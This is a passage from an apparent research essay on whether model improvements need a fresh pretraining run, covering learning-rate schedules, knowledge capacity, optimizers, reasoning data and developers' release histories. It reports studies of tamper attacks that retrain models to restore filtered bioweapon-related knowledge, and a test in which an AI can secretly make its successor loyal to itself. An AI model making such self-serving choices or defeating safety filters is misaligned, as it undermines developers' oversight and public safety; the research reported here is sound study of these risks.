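Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested the idea on open models with published checkpoints. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained at a constant learning rate for most of its run. Its sharpness stayed flat during that time, then rose steeply when the rate began to fall, and the amount it forgot in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling rate, more than the number of tokens, causes overtraining. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational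 and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

This doesn't fully contradict the small controlled experiments, where sensitivity rose with training length even though every run ended at a rate of zero. In those experiments the rate fell over the whole run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the final phase directly. In a 60-million-parameter model, lowering the rate over the last 20 percent of training gave the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5 percent gave the best balance between learning new code and forgetting old text.

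### Is this a loss of plasticity?

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new. Earlier research found that long training can reduce it, mostly in small networks and in reinforcement learning. Springer and colleagues found that heavily trained models lose old abilities more easily, while Liew and Kato found that they gain less from further training. Both papers discuss their results in terms of plasticity.

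High curvature explains the first result better than the second. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones, which is close to the opposite of lost plasticity. Liew and Kato looked for signs of damage in their own models, and only the size of the gradients showed a clear trend with D₁. The size of the weights and the variability of the training curves did not change consistently, and a direct estimate of sharpness was inconclusive.

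Returns can diminish even if the network is undamaged. A base model with more training has already learned the easy patterns, so the remaining ones are rarer or harder. If a model continues training on the same data, 1 trillion further tokens will help it less after 10 trillion than after 1 trillion. This could explain part of the slowdown on code and mathematics, but not all of it, because the D₁ + D₂ formula fails there.

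### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

If falling learning rates make a model fragile, a developer can keep a checkpoint from before the rate falls and build later versions from it. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the extreme case, in which the rate never falls before fine-tuning. The table compares these models with the best one trained with a falling rate.

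| Model | Change in loss before fine-tuning | Change in average test score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion, trained on 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 points |
| The same, plus 500 billion tokens of mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 points |

Training with a constant learning rate produced worse base models but slightly better fine-tuned ones. Models trained with a falling rate had two to three times the sharpness of those trained with a constant rate.

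A developer who wants a strong base model may still start from an undecayed checkpoint and then lower the learning rate during mid-training. The evidence for this compromise is mixed. Compared with lowering the rate in both stages of a similar schedule, it raised the score after fine-tuning by 1.3 points for the 1-billion-parameter model but lowered it by 0.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. In Liew and Kato's experiments, starting from an undecayed checkpoint roughly halved α₃ for stacking, from 0.017 to 0.009 in a separate fit to one model size, but left it unchanged for code. The other constants also changed, so the slowdown wasn't necessarily half as large.

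Other remedies change how the base model is trained. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining* uses a method that nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then calculates the update from there. This favors weights that tolerate small changes, but it roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only late in training. They applied it during 50 billion tokens of mid-training to an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. When fine-tuned on mathematics, this model forgot 31 percent less than one with ordinary mid-training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights toward zero, also makes models adapt better. In both studies, a base model with a higher loss could become the better model after fine-tuning,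 so a developer who plans many releases needs to know more than the loss to choose a base.

### Reusing one base for many releases

None of these studies followed a large model through a long series of releases, so any conclusion about such a series is an inference from their results. A developer could build each release from the one before, or return to the same early checkpoint each time. Returning to the checkpoint keeps D₁ fixed and avoids accumulating damage, but the developer has to repeat any training that the new release should inherit. Building on the latest release avoids this repetition, but D₁ grows with each release.

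The law suggests that the growth in D₁ would do little harm at first. If a 10-trillion-token base went through ten updates of 1 trillion tokens each, its total training would double and, by the stacking constants above, the exponent of D₂ would weaken from −0.029 to −0.027. That calculation treats all earlier training as a single first stage, although each update might use different data and raise and lower the learning rate again. The nearest test is the TiC-LM experiment, where replay kept small models close to retrained ones on most measures through years of monthly updates.

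The length of each update probably matters more than the number of updates. DeepSeek's conversion to sparse attention was short, and a fresh run of the same length would have produced a much weaker model. Solar Open 2's second stage was so long that reusing its predecessor's weights may have saved little. Only a comparison with a fresh run could show how much it saved.

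## Which improvements still need a fresh run?

A researcher can test whether an improvement needs a fresh run by training two models with the same total compute. Suppose a developer has pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens and spends 1 trillion more on adding the improvement. The comparison model starts from random weights and trains with the improvement for all 16 trillion tokens. If the updated model is clearly worse, the improvement needs a fresh run. If the two are about equally good, the developer can skip the fresh run and save 15 trillion tokens of new training.

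Few experiments match this design, because it takes a second full pretraining run. Most are much smaller, and many give the two models very different amounts of the new data. They also test only particular late methods, so mid-training on ten times as much data may still add something that fine-tuning failed to add. An improvement that fails the test can still be worth adding late, since a developer may prefer most of the benefit next week to all of it in three months.

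### Factual knowledge

A model that answers from memory has to store facts in its weights, and each fact takes up space. For example, a model can't work out through reasoning alone what year a university was founded, and storing one of about 500 possible years takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

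Models reach that limit only if they see each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they store about 1 bit per parameter, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), which also cites a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, and that facts that rarely appear in the training text are hard to store.

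Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same pattern in released models. The test has 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, about facts such as the year a museum was founded or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number active for each token.

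Li also estimated how much scores on different tests have risen over time among models of the same size:

| Test | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.82 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.58 points |
| Li's rare facts | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.03 points |

Newer models reason much better than older ones of the same size, but they know almost no additional rare facts. The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, though it agrees with Li's larger sample.

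The paper first attracted attention for another use of the test, estimating the sizes of closed models from their knowledge. A forum post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, questioned an early version that put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The discussion focused on the quality of the questions and how Li calculated accuracy. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives each closed model's estimated size a range extending about threefold in either direction. The trend among open models is more reliable because their sizes are known, but it depends on the same questions.

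Even if size limits how much a model can know, a developer who wants a model to know much more may not need a larger one. The best evidence is an experiment in which Lin and colleagues added Wikipedia's facts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then nearly matched the far larger DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA. At 2 bits per parameter, the small model had room for about 16 billion bits, so it had probably failed to learn those facts earlier because it had seen them too few times, rather than because it lacked space.

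Li's results also show that repetition matters. For well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent. A text about a famous bridge almost always names it but seldom says when it opened. The effects of size and repetition are hard to separate in released models, because a larger model may also need fewer exposures to learn a fact.

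A developer can add parameters to a trained model by growing it, with the diminishing returns that the saturation law describes. The new parameters hold no new facts until the model trains on text that states those facts. Suppose a developer doubles a model from 100 to 200 billion parameters and wants to store 1 bit of knowledge in each new parameter. If a typical fact takes 10 bits to store and 10 tokens to state, the new parameters can hold 10 billion facts. Showing the model each fact 100 times takes 10 trillion tokens, two-thirds of the 15 trillion in the worked example. Ordinary text often states several facts in one sentence, so the actual number of tokens could be several times smaller.

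Developers can add new knowledge to an existing model, but adding a large amount takes almost as much training as a fresh run. A developer who needs the facts only occasionally can have the model look them up instead.

### Better optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns the calculated direction of improvement into a change to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for years, sets a separate step size for each weight. Muon, a newer method, treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the size of the change across its different directions. Developers adopt a new optimizer mainly because it reaches a given loss with less compute.

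That kind of gain can't be applied to training that is already finished. Suppose a new optimizer needs only half as many tokens as the old one. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens with the old optimizer and 1 trillion with the new one has had at best the equivalent of 17 trillion tokens with the old one. A fresh run of 16 trillion tokens with the new optimizer would give it the equivalent of 32 trillion. By Liew and Kato's formula for training from scratch, this difference would lower the part of the loss that depends on training tokens by about 6 percent. By the equal-compute test, a better optimizer therefore needs a fresh run, although a developer might not want to repeat a three-month run for that reduction.

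Switching optimizers late may also do some harm. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Moonlight model described worse results when a model was pretrained with Muon and fine-tuned with Adam, or the reverse. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reproduced the problem in both directions, but the effect was small. When an Adam-pretrained model was fine-tuned on a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell to 71.0 percent of its starting value with Adam and 71.9 percent with Muon. The gap narrowed with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

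A later experiment, in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), found the problem in only one direction. The researchers fine-tuned models with 60 million parameters on school math and tracked how much they forgot. Models pretrained with AdamW did better when fine-tuned with AdamW than with Muon at every training length, while models pretrained with Muon did about equally well with either.

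The choice of optimizer in pretraining made more difference. The Muon models combined learning and remembering better than the AdamW models after 1.2 billion tokens of pretraining, but worse from 19.2 billion tokens onward. If this also holds for large models, a developer who switches to Muon for a cheaper fresh run may get a base model that forgets more in later updates.

The optimizer mismatch is a poor reason to train a new model from scratch, because the simplest remedy is to keep using the optimizer from pretraining. The evidence for the mismatch also comes from small models and short fine-tuning. Continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens might give a model time to adjust to a new optimizer.

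### Reasoning data in pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, conclude that fine-tuning can't fully make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model trained only on general web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens were questions with worked answers, taken from a large, varied collection for one model, a smaller set of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples for another, and both for the third.

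The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the smaller set. For the model without reasoning data, they also tried twice as much fine-tuning data.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with doubled fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
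| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the two columns can't be compared. Doubling the fine-tuning data helped, but not enough to match even the weakest model that had seen reasoning data earlier. Reinforcement learning didn't close the gap either. The model pretrained without reasoning data averaged 37.9, and the one pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7. On AIME 2024 they scored 12.3 and 45.2 percent.

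Adding the high-quality set to the varied one did not change the average after pretraining but raised it by more than four points after fine-tuning. A developer who tested only base models would have missed this benefit.

The comparison doesn't show that reasoning data needs a fresh run, because the models were trained on very different amounts of it. The models pretrained with reasoning data were trained on 200 billion tokens of it in pretraining alone, a fifth of their 1 trillion total. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million samples, which contained about 26 billion tokens if they were as long as the ones DeepSeek used for its R1 students. Even doubled, that is roughly a quarter of the pretraining amount. A fairer test, which Akter and colleagues didn't run, would take the model pretrained without reasoning data and mid-train it on 200 billion tokens of questions and answers.

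Part of the gap may also come from how the weaker model answered. Its average score on MMLU and MMLU-Pro fell from 47.1 percent after pretraining to 38.9 percent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the model pretrained on both sets rose from 54.5 to 64.9 percent. The test conditions changed between stages, but the drop suggests that the weaker model sometimes failed to give usable answers to questions it could have answered before.

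The mid-training results of Runwal and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a comparatively short stage of mid-training produced large gains that reinforcement learning then increased. Those experiments didn't include a model trained on the same data from the start, so they can't show whether mid-training recovers the full benefit. The two studies are good evidence that a model should be trained on reasoning data before fine-tuning, but they don't show how long before.

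### Removing dangerous knowledge

Sometimes a developer wants to keep certain knowledge out of a model. Anyone can download an open model and train it further, so a safeguard that further training easily removes offers little protection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to keep out biology that might help someone make a weapon: removing the relevant text before pretraining, and suppressing the knowledge in a finished model.

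The filter first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 listed technical terms. The strict version discards every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. The milder version runs a small classifier on the flagged documents and keeps those classified as harmless. The most compute-intensive filtering setup added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

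The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion of selected data. The researchers tested them on a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing much of it. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Choosing the longest answer was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model couldn't see the options together.

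| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final 50 billion tokens | Options visible | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. General knowledge scores fell by less than two points, and the strictness of the filter made little difference.

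The main late method was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it processes text on the unwanted topic. Before anyone tampered with the models, this worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better when the options were visible. But the protection quickly disappeared when the researchers trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the topic. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the topic.

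The researchers then trained the models on scientific papers about the topic itself. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. That is still only about 1/1,800 of the model's original training, and the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, citing the more than $200,000 it cost to create the public dataset and its questions.

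The researchers did not test filtering only late in training. They varied the filter's strictness in each stage, but every filtered model had a filter in both stages. A model already trained on the dangerous text would probably retain much of what it learned, since omitting the text from later training seldom erases that knowledge completely. The circuit-breaking results suggest that the knowledge can survive even a deliberate attempt to suppress it.

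The team also tried adding false statements about the topic to the final 50 billion tokens. This brought no clear improvement over filtering. Training on the false documents often raised the models' scores, which may be because it made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and so better at guessing.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helps against this, so the two methods work better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering also doesn't seem to work well against general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't require precise knowledge.

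Durable removal of knowledge is the clearest case for a fresh run. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens, and methods applied later fell far short of filtering. A developer who discovers another dangerous topic after training has to train again from scratch to get the same protection. A full run took about five days on 128 chips for these small models.

Distillation may offer a partial way around this. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which distilling models on filtered data suppressed abilities in students of up to 500 million parameters. But a student that starts from random weights still needs a fresh run. *DETER* (2026) tests periodic updates during pretraining that make a topic harder for the model to learn. It also cites a study in which filtering individual tokens, instead of whole documents, became more effective as models grew.

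### Text about how AI behaves

Training text includes many stories and articles about AI systems, often ones that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from this text how an AI is expected to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained in much the same way as those in *Deep Ignorance*. They wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would serve its own ends. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the new system loyal to the old one.

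They also used language models to write millions of documents about AI systems in similar situations. They trained some models on documents in which the AI behaved well and others on documents in which it behaved badly. The documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

| Training text | Harmful choices by the base model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Ordinary text without most mentions of AI | 31% |
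| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The rate also fell, from 40 to 6 percent, on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. The benefit persisted after post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

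The team then tried adding the documents late. They took a model that had finished both pretraining and mid-training and trained it on another 1 billion tokens, half of them documents about well-behaved AI and half replayed mid-training data. After post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had seen such documents throughout.

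This is one of the few experiments that come close to the equal-compute test. Both models trained on between 551 and 556 billion tokens before post-training, and the late version used only about a tenth as many of the special documents. Tice and colleagues say a full run takes about 20,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the extra billion tokens would take about 36 chip-hours. The late version also lost less general ability, averaging 47 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 45 percent for the early version and 49 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

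The researchers trained each version only once, so the two-point difference in harmful choices could be chance. A bigger uncertainty is whether the questions measure what matters, since choosing the acceptable option in a short written scenario is much easier than behaving well through days of work with real tools. The post-training also left out the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, and its safety examples mostly covered other risks, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous help.

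Some evidence even suggests that late data has more influence than early data. Including documents about badly behaved AI from the beginning left the post-trained model slightly better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. In the timing experiments, adding such documents in other ways made the finished model worse. The improvement may have occurred because a model that has learned a lot about bad behavior gives post-training a clearer target to correct. A developer doesn't seem to need a fresh run to change how a model expects an AI to act.

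### How much past progress depended on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that, over about ten years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of more than 10,000. Raw compute grew by a factor of about 10 million over the same period. The paper concludes that most of the algorithmic gain came from improvements that help more as training runs grow, and only a minor share from improvements that help equally at every scale.

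An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−0.05) with an old design and as C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is the compute used, measured in units of the budget at which the two are equally good. To match the new design, the old one needs compute of

C^(0.06/0.05) = C^1.2

which is C^0.2 times as much. At C = 1 the new design saves nothing. At C = 1,000 the old one needs about four times as much compute, and at C = 1,000,000 about sixteen times as much. A researcher who compared the designs in a small experiment would see almost no benefit. The measured rate of progress also depends on the old design chosen for comparison, as the paper points out.

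*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's abilities only while there is enough training compute to use them. Beyond that point, further improvements have no effect until training compute increases.

An improvement that depends on scale doesn't necessarily need a fresh run, because growing an existing model and training it further also uses a lot of compute. But according to the saturation law, reusing old weights saves the least in the long runs where these improvements help most.

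The conversion and growth experiments allow a rough sorting of the period's best-known innovations by whether a trained model could have received them:

- **Transformers in place of recurrent networks.** Probably not. The older networks had few parts that fit the new design, and they were small and lightly trained, so there was little worth keeping.
- **More training data for each parameter.** Partly. Researchers found in 2022 that many large models had trained on too little text. A developer could continue training such a model, but it would still be larger, and so slower to run, than necessary.
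- **Mixtures of experts.** Yes, by upcycling an ordinary model, with the greatest savings when the second stage is short.
- **Changes to attention and the encoding of positions.** Often, by the conversion methods already described.
- **Better optimizers.** Only for whatever training remains.
- **Better data.** Largely, through mid-training, at least for mathematics and code.

This sorting is an inference from later experiments, mostly on models much smaller than today's largest. The least certain entry is also the most important. If most of the past gain came from a few changes that only large runs could exploit, counting the improvements that a developer can add late is a poor way to estimate their share of progress.

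### The candidates compared

| Improvement | Can a developer add it late? | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large amount of factual knowledge | Yes, but with almost as much training as a fresh run | Li on size and rare facts; Lin and colleagues on adding Wikipedia | Medium |
| More parameters | Yes, with savings that shrink as the second stage gets longer | Liew and Kato's saturation law | Medium for the trend, low for the break-even point |
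| A better optimizer | Only for the remaining training | Arithmetic; small fine-tuning experiments on the mismatch | High that past training gains nothing, low on the harm from switching |
| Reasoning data | Not fully by fine-tuning, probably by mid-training | Akter and colleagues; Runwal and colleagues | High for fine-tuning, medium for mid-training |
| Durable removal of knowledge | No, with current methods | O'Brien and colleagues | High for small models, medium for large ones |
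| Text about well-behaved AI | Yes, with most of the benefit | Tice and colleagues | Medium for short written choices, low for real tasks |
| A new kind of attention | Often, with some loss in the cheapest conversions | DeepSeek's sparse attention; Goldstein and colleagues | High that it works, medium that it matches a fresh run |
| A design that pays off only at large scale | Unclear | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Low |

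## How often do leading developers start again from scratch?

The number of new models a company releases is a poor guide to how often it starts again from random weights. DeepSeek, which has the best-documented history, released models from two fresh training runs 16 months apart, with at least seven other versions in between. Developers that keep their weights private seldom disclose what a model's training started from, so outsiders have to infer it from the model's knowledge, its cost and the company's description of it.

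### DeepSeek and Kimi

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, after pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. The reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, used the same base model. For V3.1, released in August 2025, DeepSeek went back to V3's base checkpoint and trained it on another 840 billion tokens, mainly so it could handle longer documents. Switching to sparse attention for V3.2 took another 946 billion tokens. Over a year of updates, DeepSeek added only about 12 percent to the number of tokens the base model was originally trained on.

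DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, each pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, compared with V3's 671 billion and 37 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, its pretraining took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as V3's. DeepSeek also switched from the AdamW optimizer to Muon. Developers can't fully add improvements such as more parameters or a better optimizer to a trained model, so DeepSeek seems to have saved them for a run from scratch and made smaller changes in the meantime.

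Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 after pretraining it on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 Thinking, a version that reasons step by step, came out in November. K2.5 followed in January 2026. To make it, Moonshot trained K2's base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

| Model | Released | Starting point | Further or new pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Random weights | 14.8 trillion |
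| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | V3's base model | 0.84 trillion |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 0.95 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Random weights | More than 32 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Random weights | 15.5 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | K2's base model | About 15 trillion |

Moonshot trained K2.5 by continuing from K2, but the continuation used about as many tokens as the 15.5 trillion in K2's own pretraining. Counting only fresh runs therefore understates how much pretraining a company does. Liew and Kato's saturation law, though uncertain at this scale, suggests that a continuation this long may have saved much less than DeepSeek's did.

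### Building on another company's base

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, went further with reuse by starting from a model it hadn't trained. Users of its Composer 2 model, released in March 2026, noticed an identifier that pointed to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed that it had built the model by applying continued pretraining and reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5. A Cursor employee estimated that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model.

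Composer 2 is thus built on a model that another company had trained from scratch and released eight months earlier. Cursor used the same Kimi checkpoint again for Composer 2.5 in May, but it expected its next large improvement to come from a new model. It announced at the same time that it was training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute.

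### What Google discloses

Google publishes a model card with each Gemini release, a short document on how it built and tested the model. In some of these cards, Google states whether the model is based on an earlier one. It said that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was not a modification or a fine-tuned version of a prior model. It said that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, was based on Gemini 3 Pro.

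This is the clearest statement of its kind from a leading closed developer, though it covers only the weights. Google could have trained Gemini 3 Pro from random weights on text written by an older Gemini, and the statement would still be true. The statement also doesn't include how long the training run took.

Google's later releases were even closer together. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) described Gemini 4 Neon as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17 percent lower cost per task. We would expect a small gain and a shared version number if the two models had a common base, but names are weak evidence.

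### OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6

In late November 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model that it then deployed broadly since GPT-4o, in May 2024. This is narrower than a claim that OpenAI had stopped pretraining, though people often repeat it without its qualifications. It allows for failed runs and for fresh runs of smaller models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came from a very large pretraining run, but OpenAI offered it as a research preview and withdrew it from its API within months, so one can argue that it was never broadly deployed.

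Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a reason OpenAI might have put off another large run. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then new reinforcement learning methods made post-training far more productive. By Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could use them to cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model's pretraining cost falls from $200 million to $20 million with the new methods, while post-training still costs $2 million.

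OpenAI could have applied those methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that this would have taken too much time and too many experiments, because a larger model runs more slowly and reinforcement learning has to run it constantly. OpenAI was also short of time because of competition so, in Epoch's account, it chose a smaller model and gave it as much post-training as it could before August 2025.

Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The argument also leaves open whether OpenAI pretrained the smaller model from scratch or reused a base from the time of GPT-4o, since GPT-5's lower training compute is consistent with either.

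The advantage was bound to be temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and skipping a pretraining run would then save only half the total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

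In the meantime, OpenAI released new versions every month or two. 9to5Mac lists GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, followed by GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later, and then GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 followed on June 26, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026). GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking can't have come from consecutive training runs from scratch, but they could have come from parallel ones.

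### Dating a base model with a quiz

A model's knowledge of recent events gives an outsider something to measure. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, used it to estimate which Claude and GPT models share a base:

1. He collected events from Wikipedia pages that list them by day, such as the page on the United States in 2025.
2. He asked each model what had happened on a given day and offered eight possible answers. A model that guesses at random gets seven out of eight wrong.
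3. He plotted each model's error rate against the date of the event. The rate is low for events the training data covered well and rises toward the level of guessing for later ones.
4. He took the midpoint of the rise as the model's effective knowledge cutoff.

The rise is gradual because a model can sometimes predict what will happen soon after its data end, and because the last few months before the cutoff are thinly covered, since people keep writing about an event long after it happens. For GPT-5.4, the estimate matched OpenAI's published cutoff. Shankar also asked the models for the current date, and their answers broadly agreed with the quiz results. He left recent OpenAI models out of that test because OpenAI's software adds the real date to every request.

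Shankar found that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward all have nearly the same effective cutoff, around late December 2025, and he infers that they come from one training run. If he is right, Anthropic was still releasing models from that base more than seven months after its data ended. GPT-5.6 has a later cutoff than GPT-5.5, so Shankar infers that it has its own base checkpoint, finished around late February 2026. Luna, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, seemed to know about future events. He attributes this to its high error rate on events of every date, which leaves no clear rise in errors to mark a cutoff.

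He warns that the whole analysis is an estimate and that some of it may be completely wrong, because developers publish so little to check it against. His main assumption is that a pretraining run ends at about the same time as its data does. Any delay between the two would shift all his dates for finished runs by that amount.

A shared cutoff is also weaker evidence of a shared pretraining run than it looks. A developer can pretrain two models from random weights on the same dataset, and the quiz would give both the same date. Shankar suggests that laboratories distill one post-trained model into the smaller members of a family, but the developer must still train those smaller models from scratch unless it prunes them from the larger one.

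The opposite error, mistaking continued training for a fresh start, is possible with GPT-5.6. Shankar's result is good evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on newer data than it used for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI started again from scratch. Öncel and colleagues taught finished open models about later news with only 6 billion tokens of continued pretraining, and OpenAI could have moved an existing model's cutoff by several months in the same way.

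Opus 5 is the odd case because Anthropic gives its knowledge cutoff as May 2026, yet in Shankar's quiz it showed no more knowledge than the models with a published cutoff of January. He suspected that his questions were at fault, but other kinds, including some about version numbers of software packages, gave the same result. Anthropic may have added text from the spring only in the later stages of training, and too little of it for the model to learn individual events. In that case, May 2026 would be the date of the newest data, and the base model would be several months older. A published cutoff therefore doesn't prove that a model has a new base either.

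### Was GPT-6 Astra a fresh run?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas.

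None of these statements mentions random weights. Moonshot could also have called K2.5's 15 trillion tokens a big bet on pretraining, even though that run continued training an existing model. A fresh run is still the most likely reading. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be because Astra is a larger model, though companies can raise prices for other reasons. A larger model needs either a fresh run or model growth, and model growth saves the least compute in very long runs.

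The dates are harder to interpret. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, about two months after Shankar's estimate for GPT-5.6. That is too short for a large fresh run. If both models came from fresh runs, OpenAI must have either trained them partly in parallel or added newer data to Astra after its run began.

An estimate by the tracking site LifeArchitect supports this. Its page *GPT 6* puts Astra's pretraining between about January and July 2026, followed by reinforcement learning that paused for two weeks in August. If that is right, OpenAI started Astra's run before GPT-5.6's base was finished, and the run ended up to three months after the stated cutoff. That gap would undermine Shankar's assumption that a run ends at its data cutoff. The dates are approximate, though, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed them in its launch material.

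### Eleven weeks of releases

OpenAI then released new versions much faster than anyone could train models of this scale one after another. The table gives each model's score at its highest effort setting on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Points above GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost per task | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
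| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | 0 | $1.99 | $4/$20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 6 | $3.26 | $10/$50 |
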